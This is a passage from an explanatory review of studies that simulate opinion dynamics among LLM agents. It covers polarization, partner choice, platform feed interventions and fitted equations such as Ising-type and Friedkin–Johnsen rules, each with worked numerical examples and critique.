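where fₖ is the share of agents at position k. The starting population has a level of 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. The maximum is 2. Like conviction in the earlier section on measurement, the level can't distinguish two extreme camps from unanimous support for one extreme view. A fall in it can mean that two camps have moved closer together, or that one of them has shrunk.

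### Why the left camp was larger

To find out why the camps were uneven, Piao and colleagues paired agents who held the same stance and had one argue for it. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, but no left-leaning agents switched to the right.

The agents' messages show how this happened. One agent with a neutral stance wrote, "I strongly support the Democratic party." Another started on the right and read a friend's case for the Conservatives, based on economic growth and personal responsibility. It decided that the Liberals better matched those values and moved to the far left. Piao and colleagues call such errors self-inconsistency, and they were 6.8 percentage points more common among right-leaning agents than left-leaning ones.

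The self-inconsistency rate is the average number of positions an agent moves after one message from somebody who agrees with it, weighting the five starting stances equally. If agents at four of the stances never move, and 10% of those on the far right jump three positions to the moderate left, the rate is (0.1 × 3)/5 = 0.06. Any movement counts as inconsistent, even when a moderate agent becomes more extreme after hearing a second good argument for its own side. But Piao and colleagues also explain the polarization by the accumulation of such arguments, which could hardly be the cause in a population with a rate of 0.

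They addressed this by adding a self-check after each stage. They prompted the model to check whether a message expressed the agent's stance, whether it was persuasive enough, and whether a change of stance was plausible given what the agent had read. If the answer was no, the model had to try again. The self-check cut the inconsistency rate by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue. In full networks of self-checking agents, the two camps ended up about equal.

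Piao and colleagues conclude that the split results from interaction and not from the model's bias. The self-check is weak support for this, because it also makes it harder for agents to change their minds. In the 2025 preprint, more than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once, and updates about the parties took more than four retries on average. An agent that used up its retries was inactive for that stage and kept its old stance. This works much like an anchor, and it would help the smaller camp keep its members regardless of what had been drawing them away.

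A model's leaning toward one side can explain why one camp is larger, but not why the other camp survives and grows more extreme. That could happen if the model tends to restate any assigned view more strongly each time it writes down its reasons. Two camps would then form even if the agents never exchanged messages. The control run without interaction, described in the previous section, would test this.

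The favored side also varies by model. In the same setup, networks based on GPT-4o and ChatGLM leaned left, while those based on Llama 3 leaned right. Claude 3 answered only about 10% of the political prompts, so Piao and colleagues left it out.

### How the choice of partners preserves a camp

As the runs went on, agents increasingly talked to members of their own camp. These conversations eventually made up 48.5% to 88.3% of the total, depending on the issue. Part of this rise would have happened even with random partners, because the camps grow as neutral agents join them. If 30% of agents lean each way and the rest are neutral, 18% of random pairs are in the same camp. Once the neutral agents have joined and the two camps are equal, 50% are. But assortativity, which corrects for this effect, also rose, so the agents were also sorting themselves by camp.

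Piao and colleagues then stopped the agents from choosing whom they talked to. In one version, agents talked to random others, and in another, they kept their initial contacts throughout. In both, one camp ended up with about 75% of the agents. It seems that choosing partners mainly protects the smaller camp. An agent surrounded by its own side rarely hears the arguments that would convert it, while in a mixed network, the larger side or the side the model is biased toward keeps gaining members.

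Results from changing the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, support the same conclusion. At 0.5 instead of 1, agents changed only 1.32% of their ties per step, less than half the rate at 1. They mostly kept their random first contacts, clustered less and became less polarized.

In these runs, stances and ties changed together, so it is hard to tell which drove the other. Cau and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the ties in the two-camp Ship of Theseus debates from the previous section. They used five networks, with homophily settings from 0, where agents connect only across camps, to 1, where they connect only within their own camp. They ran each network ten times, for 100 rounds per run.

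When the camps were equal in size, Llama 3.2 agents moved toward mild or moderate agreement within about 20 rounds at settings of 0 and 0.25, and more slowly at 0.5 and 0.75. At 1, several different stances remained at the end. A few ties must have crossed the camps even at that setting, because the code never changes the stances of two agents who already agree. Gemma 3 agents moved only when they knew their neighbors' opinions. When they did know them, they shifted toward agreement at the low settings, but at 0.75 both extremes survived, and at 1 the split stayed almost intact.

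Separation therefore preserved the camps with both models, but contact dissolved them only when the model's agents responded to it. In a version with 70 agents against the statement and 30 in favor, informed Llama agents who met only the other camp ended with about 90% choosing "agree." The division ended because most of the majority adopted the minority's side rather than compromising, and that was also the side the model leaned toward. Cau and colleagues used a single network for each combination of settings, so their ten runs don't show how much the results would differ on another network with the same homophily.

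Agents do not always choose partners who resemble them. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents personas but no topic or goal. The agents could post publicly, send private messages, join group chats or do nothing. In each of ten runs, communication was broad at first and then narrowed to a few lasting pairs. The agents showed no preference for others from their own region and only a weak one for similar personalities.

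In studies where agents pick partners from a list, they strongly favor similar ones, and Alisch and colleagues cite one such study in which agents exaggerated political homophily in particular. A list of profiles makes similarity the obvious basis for choosing, whereas a conversation offers others. In the main setup, pairs who expressed similar and unusually strong emotions at first contact were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting partners, but this did not recur with Llama 4 Scout. Region and personality are distinct from politics, so political clustering could still appear in such a world. Assortativity and regional homophily were two of the five measures, out of 37, that were not stable across the ten runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how strongly agents cluster.

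*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents, with 7 million posts by about 32,000 agents. It found both homophily and social influence, as in human networks, so clustering among AI agents isn't just a product of one research team's prompts. But the cause is hard to establish from observational data. Two connected agents may write alike because one influenced the other, because they were alike when they connected, or because their creators had similar tastes. Researchers can rerun a simulation with the ties fixed to help separate these explanations, but they can't rerun a year of Chirper.ai.

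### How human-like is the split?

In the 2025 preprint, Piao and colleagues called the polarization "human-like" and wrote that their remedies could be "readily transferred to human communication." The journal version drops "human-like" from the title, describes the patterns as consistent with human studies, and presents the remedies as hypotheses about networks of AI agents. The prompts and the human evidence both favor the journal version's narrower claim.

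When Piao and colleagues asked agents to rate one another from 1 to 5, the agents gave the best ratings to their own camp and the worst to the other, although nobody had told them to prefer like-minded partners or think badly of opponents. They described most agents in positive terms but called some opponents "rigid" or "opinionated."

Other parts of the prompts do push agents apart. In the preprint's version, every agent begins by writing a tweet to "persuade yourself" of its assigned stance. It then sees its partner's stance next to its own and is asked, "Would you enjoy continue sharing your thoughts with that person?" Agents therefore choose partners by enjoyment while looking at how they disagree. The messages are attempts to persuade, so agents rarely have a reason to ask a question or admit a doubt.

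The update prompt then includes the question "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency," and the neutral option on the parties is to "not have a tendency," so an agent that answers yes can't stay neutral. This wording can't fully explain the split, because neutral agents were most common at the end on that same issue. But nobody can say how much of the split comes from asking agents to persuade and be persuaded until someone runs the simulation with agents that only exchange information.

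The claim that the agents resemble humans also rests on two patterns that Piao and colleagues matched to research on people. One is the echo-chamber effect, in which contact with like-minded others makes people more extreme. Agents in the simulation tended to become more extreme after hearing from more radical members of their own camp. But plain averaging would have the same result, because an agent at 1 whose neighbors are at 2 becomes more extreme when it averages its stance with theirs. Averaging can't explain why the middle of the whole population emptied, so some other process was also involved, but this test doesn't isolate it.

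In the backfire effect, contact with opposing views pushes people further in their original direction. Piao and colleagues found that agents sometimes became more extreme after meeting opponents. In the preprint, this affected only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents, and some averages in the journal version are based on as few as 22 interactions. Agents also read messages from their allies before each update, and those messages could have caused the shift instead.

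The human backfire effect is in doubt. A well-known experiment published by Christopher Bail and colleagues in 2018 found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. But Piao and colleagues also discuss the work of the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who finds that persuasive information usually moves people of different groups in the same direction, though he allows for exceptions when a message signals which party supports a position. Piao and colleagues suggest that their simulation falls under this exception because the agents always saw each other's stances. They may be right, but the rare backfire among their agents would then support the disputed human effect only when messages carry such signals.

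Human echo chambers are also less complete than the term suggests. In a 2023 study of Facebook by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, the median user got 50.4% of the content they saw from like-minded sources, and 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of it from them. For the agents, the figures were 48.2% and 29.1%. These figures are similar, but they measure how much like-minded content people and agents received, not its effect on them. According to the title of the Facebook study, like-minded sources are "prevalent but not polarizing."

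Piao and colleagues also compared the final shares of left, neutral and right agents with human data. The simulated shares differed from the human ones by 0.21 on average, while the human datasets differed from one another by 0.45. The left was 49 percentage points larger than the right in a dataset of Twitter users, but smaller than the right in one of Facebook content. Because the human data vary this much, many different simulations would pass the test.

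### Five ways to intervene in a divided network

Piao and colleagues next tried five ways to reduce the polarization. Each time, they took the network that had split over the parties, changed one thing at step 35 and compared the next few steps with the unchanged run. Two interventions changed who agents heard from. In one, agents talked to random partners, and in the other, they received messages only from contacts with moderate opposing views. Two more added a sentence to the prompt, telling agents either that they had no tendency to avoid different views when choosing partners or that they had no confirmation bias when updating their stances. In the fifth, a neutral influencer sent messages to everyone.

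The table gives the results, partly calculated from the published confidence intervals. Without intervention, polarization was about 1.29 on the scale from 0 to 2, and about 48% of interactions were within a camp.

| Intervention | Fall in polarization level | As a percentage | Fall in same-camp interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be open-minded | 0.152 | 11.8% | 3 points |
| Neutral influencer | 0.114 | 8.8% | 4 points |
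| Random partners | 0.037 | about 3% | 20 points |
| Messages from moderate opponents only | 0.019 | about 2% | 48 points |
| Instruction to accept diverse partners | 0.006 | under 1% | 1 point |

The interventions that most changed the agents' contacts had little effect on their stances. Even when agents heard from nobody in their own camp, polarization fell by only about 2%. Random partners also had a small effect, but according to the preprint it was limited to the right-leaning camp, so the two camps did not reconcile. Similarly, one side took over in the networks that had random partners from the start.

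The instruction to accept diverse partners failed because of how the code replaces partners. An agent gets a new partner only if it declines to continue with an old one. By step 35, most agents' contacts were already like-minded, and an agent told to be less choosy had less reason to drop them. The network stopped changing, and agents kept talking to others who shared their views.

Piao and colleagues report that all five effects were statistically significant, but each test compared six successive time steps from the changed run with six from the original. Successive steps resemble each other because most agents keep their stances, so the tests show that these two runs differed but not that another pair would differ in the same way. This may not matter much for the two largest effects, but the order of the smaller ones could easily change if the runs were repeated.

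### What an instruction to be open-minded corresponds to

The most successful intervention added a sentence to the update prompt telling the model that it does not have confirmation bias ("You DO NOT have...") and explaining what the bias is. The model receives this while it is deciding whether the other side has persuaded it, so the researchers are close to telling it what to answer. Chuang and colleagues did the reverse in the experiment described in the previous section, keeping agents divided by prompting them to have confirmation bias.

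People can't be made more open-minded by an instruction, as agents can. A teacher or a campaign can recommend open-mindedness, but the listener may disagree, forget, or think the advice is meant for the other side. Giving agents this instruction shows what would happen if everyone were already more open-minded, but it leaves out the difficult task of making them so.

Piao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, based on a human experiment by Eric Groenendyk and Yanna Krupnikov. Agents discussing abortion read about an invented study that linked open-mindedness to a better marriage, a higher income and a higher IQ, and then had to explain why the link might exist. In the simulation, 95% of the agents gave an explanation, compared with 80% of the people in the original experiment. Polarization then fell by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. It fell significantly when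 the agents both read about the study and heard only from the opposing camp, and by more than when they heard only from that camp without reading about the study.

The 1% and the 11.8% come from different issues, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that most of the larger effect came from giving an order. That isn't a problem for a network of AI agents, because whoever runs the agents can add the order to their prompts. The smaller figure is more relevant to a government or a social media company that wants to bring people together, though it also comes from agents rather than people.

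The neutral influencer has a closer human counterpart, such as a trusted news service, but that counterpart doesn't have the same reach. The influencer could send every agent up to two messages per step, and agents began with an average of four contacts, so neutral messages could make up about a third of what an agent read. Few people get a third of their political messages from one impartial source, and those who do have usually chosen it.

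### Six changes to a social media platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested six changes a platform could make to what its users see. They simulated 500 agents with personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Its timeline showed five posts from accounts it followed and five that the code chose from other accounts, favoring popular posts. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each version of the platform had five runs.

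The personas fixed each agent's party, so this study examines whom agents follow and who gets attention, not persuasion. Larooij and Törnberg measured partisan clustering with the E–I index, the share of ties between groups minus the share within them. On the unchanged platform it was −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a group. Attention was very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one account has everything), was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

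More partisan agents also had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. Partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in followers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was almost zero. Larooij and Törnberg link this correlation to the "social media prism," Bail's term for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is.

The table shows how the changes affected the most popular accounts and posts.

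| Platform | Most followers | Most reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 203 | 243 |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 |
| Less popular posts favored | 132 | 121 |
| Posts from political opponents favored | 188 | 181 |
| Empathetic and well-reasoned posts favored | 168 | 180 |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 |

Showing the newest posts first did the most to spread attention evenly. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility. But partisan clustering remained, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the rest of the feed is unfiltered. Since the original link was so weak, five runs are too few to make this side effect convincing.

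Bridging, which favors empathetic and well-reasoned posts, was the only change that clearly weakened the link between partisanship and attention. It also raised the share of ties between groups from about 8% to 13%. But attention became slightly more unequal overall, because a small set of high-scoring posts kept appearing. The most popular account had fewer followers than the most popular account on the unchanged platform, so a researcher who looked only at top accounts would have missed the rise in inequality.

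The other changes had smaller effects. Favoring less popular posts reduced inequality somewhat but had no measurable effect on clustering or extremity. Agents who saw more posts from opponents kept engaging with their own side. Hiding biographies made little difference. Hiding the counts led agents to follow and repost more, apparently because they had been using them to decide whom to follow.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems don't depend on recommendation algorithms, because they appeared on a minimal platform. Their results support this better for the clustering than for the inequality. The unchanged platform used a simple algorithm that filled half of each timeline and favored popular posts. Removing it sharply reduced the inequality but left the clustering at about the same level, so in this simulation the clustering must come from the agents' choices of what to repost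 and whom to follow.

People might not choose the same way as the agents. Larooij and Törnberg made each change more drastic than a real platform could and treat the effects as upper bounds, but they are upper bounds only if people are no more responsive than the agents. If language models exaggerate political homophily, as the study cited by Alisch and colleagues found, people might follow opponents more readily than the agents do, and the same change might have a larger effect.

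The results also depend on how success is measured. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), Törnberg and three other colleagues compared three feeds and found that conversation between parties was most constructive on the one that favored posts liked by political opponents. They judged the feed by the tone of conversations instead of the pattern of ties, and people can become more polite to their opponents without following any more of them. The feed also selected posts differently from the later bridging feed.

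Direct comparisons with people are still rare in this work. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways to make 13,835 agents engage more with verified news: adding news posts to the feed, moving them higher up and attaching celebrity endorsements. All three worked, and moving the posts up worked best. Adding posts had an effect in the same direction as in a similar experiment on people, and about as large for the amount of news added. The researchers did not make this comparison for moving posts up, so its advantage is still a prediction.

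## Describing the trajectories with an equation

Although a language model's update rule is hidden, researchers can record how agents' stances change and look for a simple equation that closely reproduces those changes. Making predictions with the equation takes almost no computation, while one round of a real simulation can take hundreds of model calls. The equation also lets researchers compare language models by a few numbers, such as the weight their agents give to neighbors. By adding or removing one term at a time, researchers can see whether neighbors, initial stances or the model's own leaning matter most.

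Because an equation with enough adjustable numbers can match even random noise, researchers should fit it to some runs and test it on others.

### Friends, opponents and social pressure

El and colleagues fitted an equation from physics to 9,600 simulated groups of 32 agents. The groups covered every combination of four small language models, 60 questions and ten networks, with four runs of each. Forty questions were competition math problems with two possible answers, and each agent answering them received the worked solution to a different problem. The other twenty were political statements such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society," and each agent responding to them had a persona based on a real survey respondent.

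Every tie was either friendly or unfriendly. Each agent's prompt listed messages from friendly neighbors under a heading about sources the agent tends to agree with, and those from unfriendly neighbors under a heading about sources it tends to disagree with. In each of eight rounds, agents read their messages, gave an answer without reasoning, and wrote two sentences supporting it.

The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied a lot from one attempt to the next, because neighbors can't influence an agent that always answers the same way. The results therefore may not carry over to questions that the model answers consistently.

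Most agents never switched sides. Among those that did, the largest number switched more than twice, and comparatively few switched once and stayed. Counting converts after a single round would therefore include many agents that were about to switch back. Groups usually began undecided and grew more committed. On math problems, majorities went from wrong to correct more often than from correct to wrong. On political statements, groups based on three of the four models drifted to the right. With Gemma, for instance, the share of groups leaning right rose from 75% to 96%.

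To explain these patterns, El and colleagues assume that agents prefer to agree with friends, disagree with opponents and follow their own predispositions. Write sᵢ for agent i's opinion, which is +1 or −1, and Jᵢⱼ for the tie between agents i and j, which is +1 if friendly, −1 if unfriendly and 0 if they don't communicate. The predisposition gᵢ is positive if the agent leans toward +1. The total pressure in the group, which physicists would call its energy, is

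E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

The factor ½ is there because the double sum counts each pair twice. A friendly pair adds −1 to the total if the two agree and +1 if they disagree, and an unfriendly pair does the opposite.

To get a rule for one agent, hold everyone else's opinion fixed. The terms that involve agent i add up to −sᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ. The pressure is then −fᵢ if the agent chooses +1 and fᵢ if it chooses −1. In statistical physics, each option has a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where a larger β means less randomness. Dividing the value for +1 by the sum of both values gives

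P(sᵢ = +1) = e^(βfᵢ) / (e^(βfᵢ) + e^(−βfᵢ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βfᵢ))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the pressures balance. De Marzo and colleagues used the same curve for agents that follow the majority, but here each agent responds to its own neighbors instead of to the whole group.

With a single β, an unfriendly neighbor repels as strongly as a friendly one attracts. El and colleagues got much better predictions with three couplings: β⁺ for friendly ties, β⁻ for unfriendly ties and β₀ for all ties. The weight on a neighbor's opinion is then β₀ + β⁺ if the tie is friendly and β₀ − β⁻ if it is unfriendly. The rule adds the weighted opinions to the predisposition to get a total h, and the probability of choosing +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

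Suppose a friendly neighbor has a weight of 0.6 and an unfriendly one has a weight of −0.1. An agent with a predisposition of −0.8 has three friendly and two unfriendly neighbors, all at +1.

| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly neighbors | 3 × 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unfriendly neighbors | 2 × (−0.1) | −0.2 |
| Predisposition | | −0.8 |
| Total h | | 0.8 |

The agent chooses +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. Without neighbors, the probability would be 0.31. If one friend switched to −1, h would fall to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. If the coupling were 0.6 for every neighbor, the two opponents would contribute −1.2 to h instead of −0.2, and the probability would be 0.45.

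The next table gives the weights that El and colleagues estimated.

| Model | Friendly, math | Unfriendly, math | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only GPT-4o mini agents moved clearly away from their opponents, and only on politics. In most other cases, agents moved toward sources they supposedly disagreed with, though less than they moved toward friends. This helps explain why consensus was more common than lasting division, since two camps need some repulsion, or strong opposing predispositions, to stay apart.

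The difference in weight between friends and opponents is good evidence of social influence, because El and colleagues drew the signs of the ties at random in the networks they used for fitting. The part of the weight that friends and opponents share is weaker evidence. All agents in a group run on one model, so if the model tends to agree with a statement, an agent and its neighbors will tend to hold the same view even without influencing each other. The predisposition is meant to account for this, but the equation calculates it from short numerical summaries of the persona and the question, and this calculation was fitted on only ten political statements, which is probably too few to capture the model's bias on each statement.

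There is a similar doubt about why groups found the right answers. When El and colleagues gave correct and incorrect friends separate weights, correct friends had more influence. With GPT-4o mini, for example, β⁺ was 2.29 for correct friends and 1.98 for incorrect ones. But suppose the weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and an agent has three correct friends and one incorrect friend. The pull toward the right answer is 3.3 − 0.9 = 2.4. Equal weights of 1 would give a pull of 2, and a leaning of 0.4 toward the right answer would make up the difference, as it would for any other split among four friends. Researchers therefore can't easily tell whether correct agents are more persuasive or whether every agent already leans toward the truth.

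### Predicting one round and predicting a whole run

If nine in ten agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, a rule predicting that no agent ever switches is right 90% of the time without explaining why opinions change. To avoid rewarding such rules, El and colleagues used balanced accuracy. They sorted the observed updates into four groups (agents who stayed at +1, stayed at −1, switched to +1 or switched to −1), calculated the accuracy for each group and averaged the four results. The no-change rule scores 50% because it is always right for the agents who stayed and always wrong for those who switched.

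In a one-step test, the equation receives every agent's actual opinion and predicts the next round. In a rollout, it receives only the opening opinions and predicts all eight rounds, so early mistakes affect later predictions. The table gives balanced accuracy on new questions and new random networks. The last two columns are for simpler rules, one in which agents respond to the average opinion of the whole group and one in which no agent changes its opinion.

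| Model and topic | One step | Rollout | Rollout, group average | Rollout, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, politics | 86.3 | 77.2 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemma, politics | 75.1 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen, politics | 78.8 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama, politics | 80.8 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, math | 85.0 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemma, math | 80.8 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 62.2 |
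| Qwen, math | 85.2 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama, math | 76.4 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 56.8 |

The equation scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead but only 61% to 77% in rollouts, where it predicted a whole run. For Gemma and Llama on math, knowing who talks to whom helped predict the next round but added almost nothing in rollouts, where the equation was hardly better than the group-average rule. Knowing the network helped more on politics and with GPT-4o mini.

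El and colleagues also tested the equation on 64 agents, half based on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored about as well as it did with the small models, with 82% on politics and 80% on math one step ahead, and 70% and 67% in rollouts. But the group-average rule did better in the math rollouts, at 71%. The test used the same network for fitting and testing, so it doesn't show that the equation would work for these models on other networks.

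Chance limits how accurate any rollout can be. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. A group might reach a clear majority in one run and remain split in the next, only because the models sampled different words. The best benchmark for a rollout would be how well one run predicts another run of the same group. They made this comparison for the type of group outcome but not for the opinions of individual agents, so it is unclear how far 61% to 77% is from the best possible score.

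The equation was better at predicting how often each outcome would occur. To test this, the researchers drew each predicted opinion at random according to its calculated probability, then sorted the simulated groups into five types, such as those that kept their first majority and those that overturned it. On average, the shares of these types differed from the real ones by about 3 percentage points on math and 5 on politics. In a study of rival doctrines, such an equation might estimate how often each doctrine wins from a given start, even though it couldn't predict the winner of a particular run.

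### Why groups rarely stay undecided

El and colleagues used the fitted equation to explain why groups grow more committed. They divided h by a number T, the social temperature, which determines how random the updates are and is separate from the language model's temperature setting. With h = 0.8, the probability of choosing +1 is 0.96 at T = 0.25, 0.69 at T = 1, and 0.55 at T = 4. At high temperatures, agents choose almost at random, so the group stays close to evenly divided. At low temperatures, they almost always follow the pressure on them, and the group settles into a stable arrangement.

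The size of the majority fluctuates most at an intermediate temperature, which El and colleagues call the critical temperature. To find it, they ran the equation for 500 steps at each of 41 temperatures and measured the fluctuations after the first 200 steps. The fitted equation corresponds to T = 1, which was below the average critical temperature for all four models on both kinds of question. Below the critical temperature, indecision is unstable because once a few connected agents happen to agree, they reinforce one another's opinion and draw in others.

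This explanation fits the observed rise in conviction, but it comes from varying the social temperature in the equation, not in the agents themselves. To test it, researchers could reduce the number of messages per agent until the equation predicts that the group will stay undecided, then check whether the group does. El and colleagues suggest intervening on ties, messages and opening opinions in future work.

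### Do agents stay within the range of their opening opinions?

Averaging can't move an agent outside the range of the starting stances. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule can't either, because the starting stances it pulls agents back toward are within that range. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether this rule describes language-model agents.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah is fictional, so the models had little prior knowledge of him. The agents' opening stances ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A program trained on tweets scored the sentiment of every message. To test Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, they kept each agent's opening opinion in its prompt. They then estimated how much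 weight each agent gave to each of the others and how open it was to influence, choosing the values that minimized the squared prediction errors.

Average openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so the agents were only weakly attached to their opening stances, even though the prompt repeated them. He and his colleagues concluded that the agents' behavior was largely consistent with Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, except for Mistral Large, which had the largest errors.

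This test is easy to pass because the rule has 25 adjustable numbers for five agents, and each discussion supplies only 95 updates to fit them to. The researchers report no test on new discussions. The errors also depend on how much the agents' opinions change, and almost any rule fits a group that settles quickly. In a group of five different models, the estimated weight that DeepSeek gave to Qwen was 0.76 without the opening opinions in the prompt and 0 with them. Either adding those opinions eliminated Qwen's influence on DeepSeek, or the data were too sparse to determine the weights.

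In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu checked whether agents' beliefs stay within the range they started in. Three agents without personas diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, assigning probabilities to their top five out of 42 diseases. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own last answer and that of one other agent, with explanations, and answered again. The researchers ran each of ten cases three times with each of three language models, for 90 runs in total. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the agents started with nearly identical beliefs. The probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, whereas averaging would have kept it near 0.60.

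Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a position the agent never stated but keeps moving toward. If agent i hears agent j, then

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + kᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ(t))

where bᵢ is the anchor and kᵢ is its strength. With kᵢ = 0, agents only average. If bᵢ is the agent's opening opinion, the rule is Friedkin and Johnsen's. Suppose all agents start at 0.60 with an anchor at 0.95 and a strength of 0.34. Nobody disagrees, so only the anchor matters. The next opinion is 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35 = 0.72, and after five rounds it is 0.91.

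In 77% of runs with Llama, some agent's probability for the correct disease went more than 0.10 outside the opening range, compared with 23% for Qwen3 32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. With a margin of only 0.02, the figure was about 75% for all three models, but chance could explain that, because each run has three opening values and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen varied randomly around the same level, the highest would come from a later round five times out of six.

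The researchers then fitted each rule to two runs of a case and tested it on the third. They scored only the changes in opinion, so predicting that agents would keep their opinions added nothing to a rule's score. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average change every time, and negative for worse ones.

| Model | Friedkin–Johnsen, fitted runs | Hidden anchor, fitted runs | Friedkin–Johnsen, new runs | Hidden anchor, new runs |
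|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor looked better for every model on the runs used for fitting, but on new runs it helped only with Llama and made the predictions much worse with gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model and one task, and that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers without finding it inside the model. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule also predicted very little on new runs, so gpt-oss agents are not good evidence for it either.

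The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the study by He and colleagues, the agents started at opposite ends of the scale, so they had almost no room to leave the opening range, whatever influenced them. Agents discussing an invented person also had less reason to share a prior view than agents diagnosing a disease. A study could settle the question by using the same models on both tasks, starting some groups close together and others far apart, and including the opening opinion in only half of the prompts. Groups with different opening opinions should end with different opinions under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, but with roughly the same opinion if hidden anchors dominate.

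*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this last point. Its agents usually reached consensus, but the opinion they settled on depended largely on the topic and the model's biases, and hardly at all on their initial opinions.

### A pull that all agents share

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compared eight rules to find out which forces matter. Thirty agents based on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control. For each combination, the researchers fitted the rules to 24 runs and tested them on eight others. Leaving out homophily, their fullest rule is

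xᵢ(t+1) = w₁xᵢ(t) + w₂(average of i's neighbors) + w₃xᵢ(0) + w₄b

The four weights add up to 1. The position b is a hidden anchor that all agents share, much like the topic bias that Brockers and colleagues measured in conversations between two agents. The table shows the error in the group's predicted mean opinion, added up over a run, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model and topic | No shared pull | Shared pull | Shared pull, no neighbors |
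|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, climate | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, guns | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama, climate | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama, guns | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama, vaccines | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, climate | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, guns | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, vaccines | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The shared pull reduced the error in every case, by up to 88%. The weight of the opening stance never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts reminded agents of their assigned view at every post. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbors reduced the error by at most about 15%, and by almost nothing once the rule included the shared pull. (Agents in this study couldn't choose whom to hear from, so it doesn't show whether homophily matters when they can.)

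The most surprising result is in the last column, where a rule in which agents never hear one another predicted the group's mean almost as well as the full rule. This measure favors the shared pull, because averaging with neighbors brings agents together but usually moves the group's mean very little. But the rule without neighbors also predicted the spread of opinions about as well as the others. The shared pull improved predictions of the mean but not of the spread, so these equations are more useful for predicting where a group is heading than how divided it will be.

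This seems to contradict El and colleagues, who found that neighbors mattered a great deal, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. They selected questions on which the models wavered, while Probine and colleagues chose contested public issues on which training may have given the models a definite view. The fitted weights also varied by topic. For Gemma agents, the weight on neighbors was 0.16 for gun control but only 0.02 for vaccines, so a single weight can't describe how strongly neighbors influence a model across topics.

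Probine and colleagues warn that b may combine several influences, including the model's prior views, its behavioral training, the prompts, the language typical of a topic and the scoring method. A tendency to agree could also contribute, since all nine estimates of b were on the side of agreeing with the statement. Repeating the runs with reversed statements would show how much of the pull comes from that tendency.

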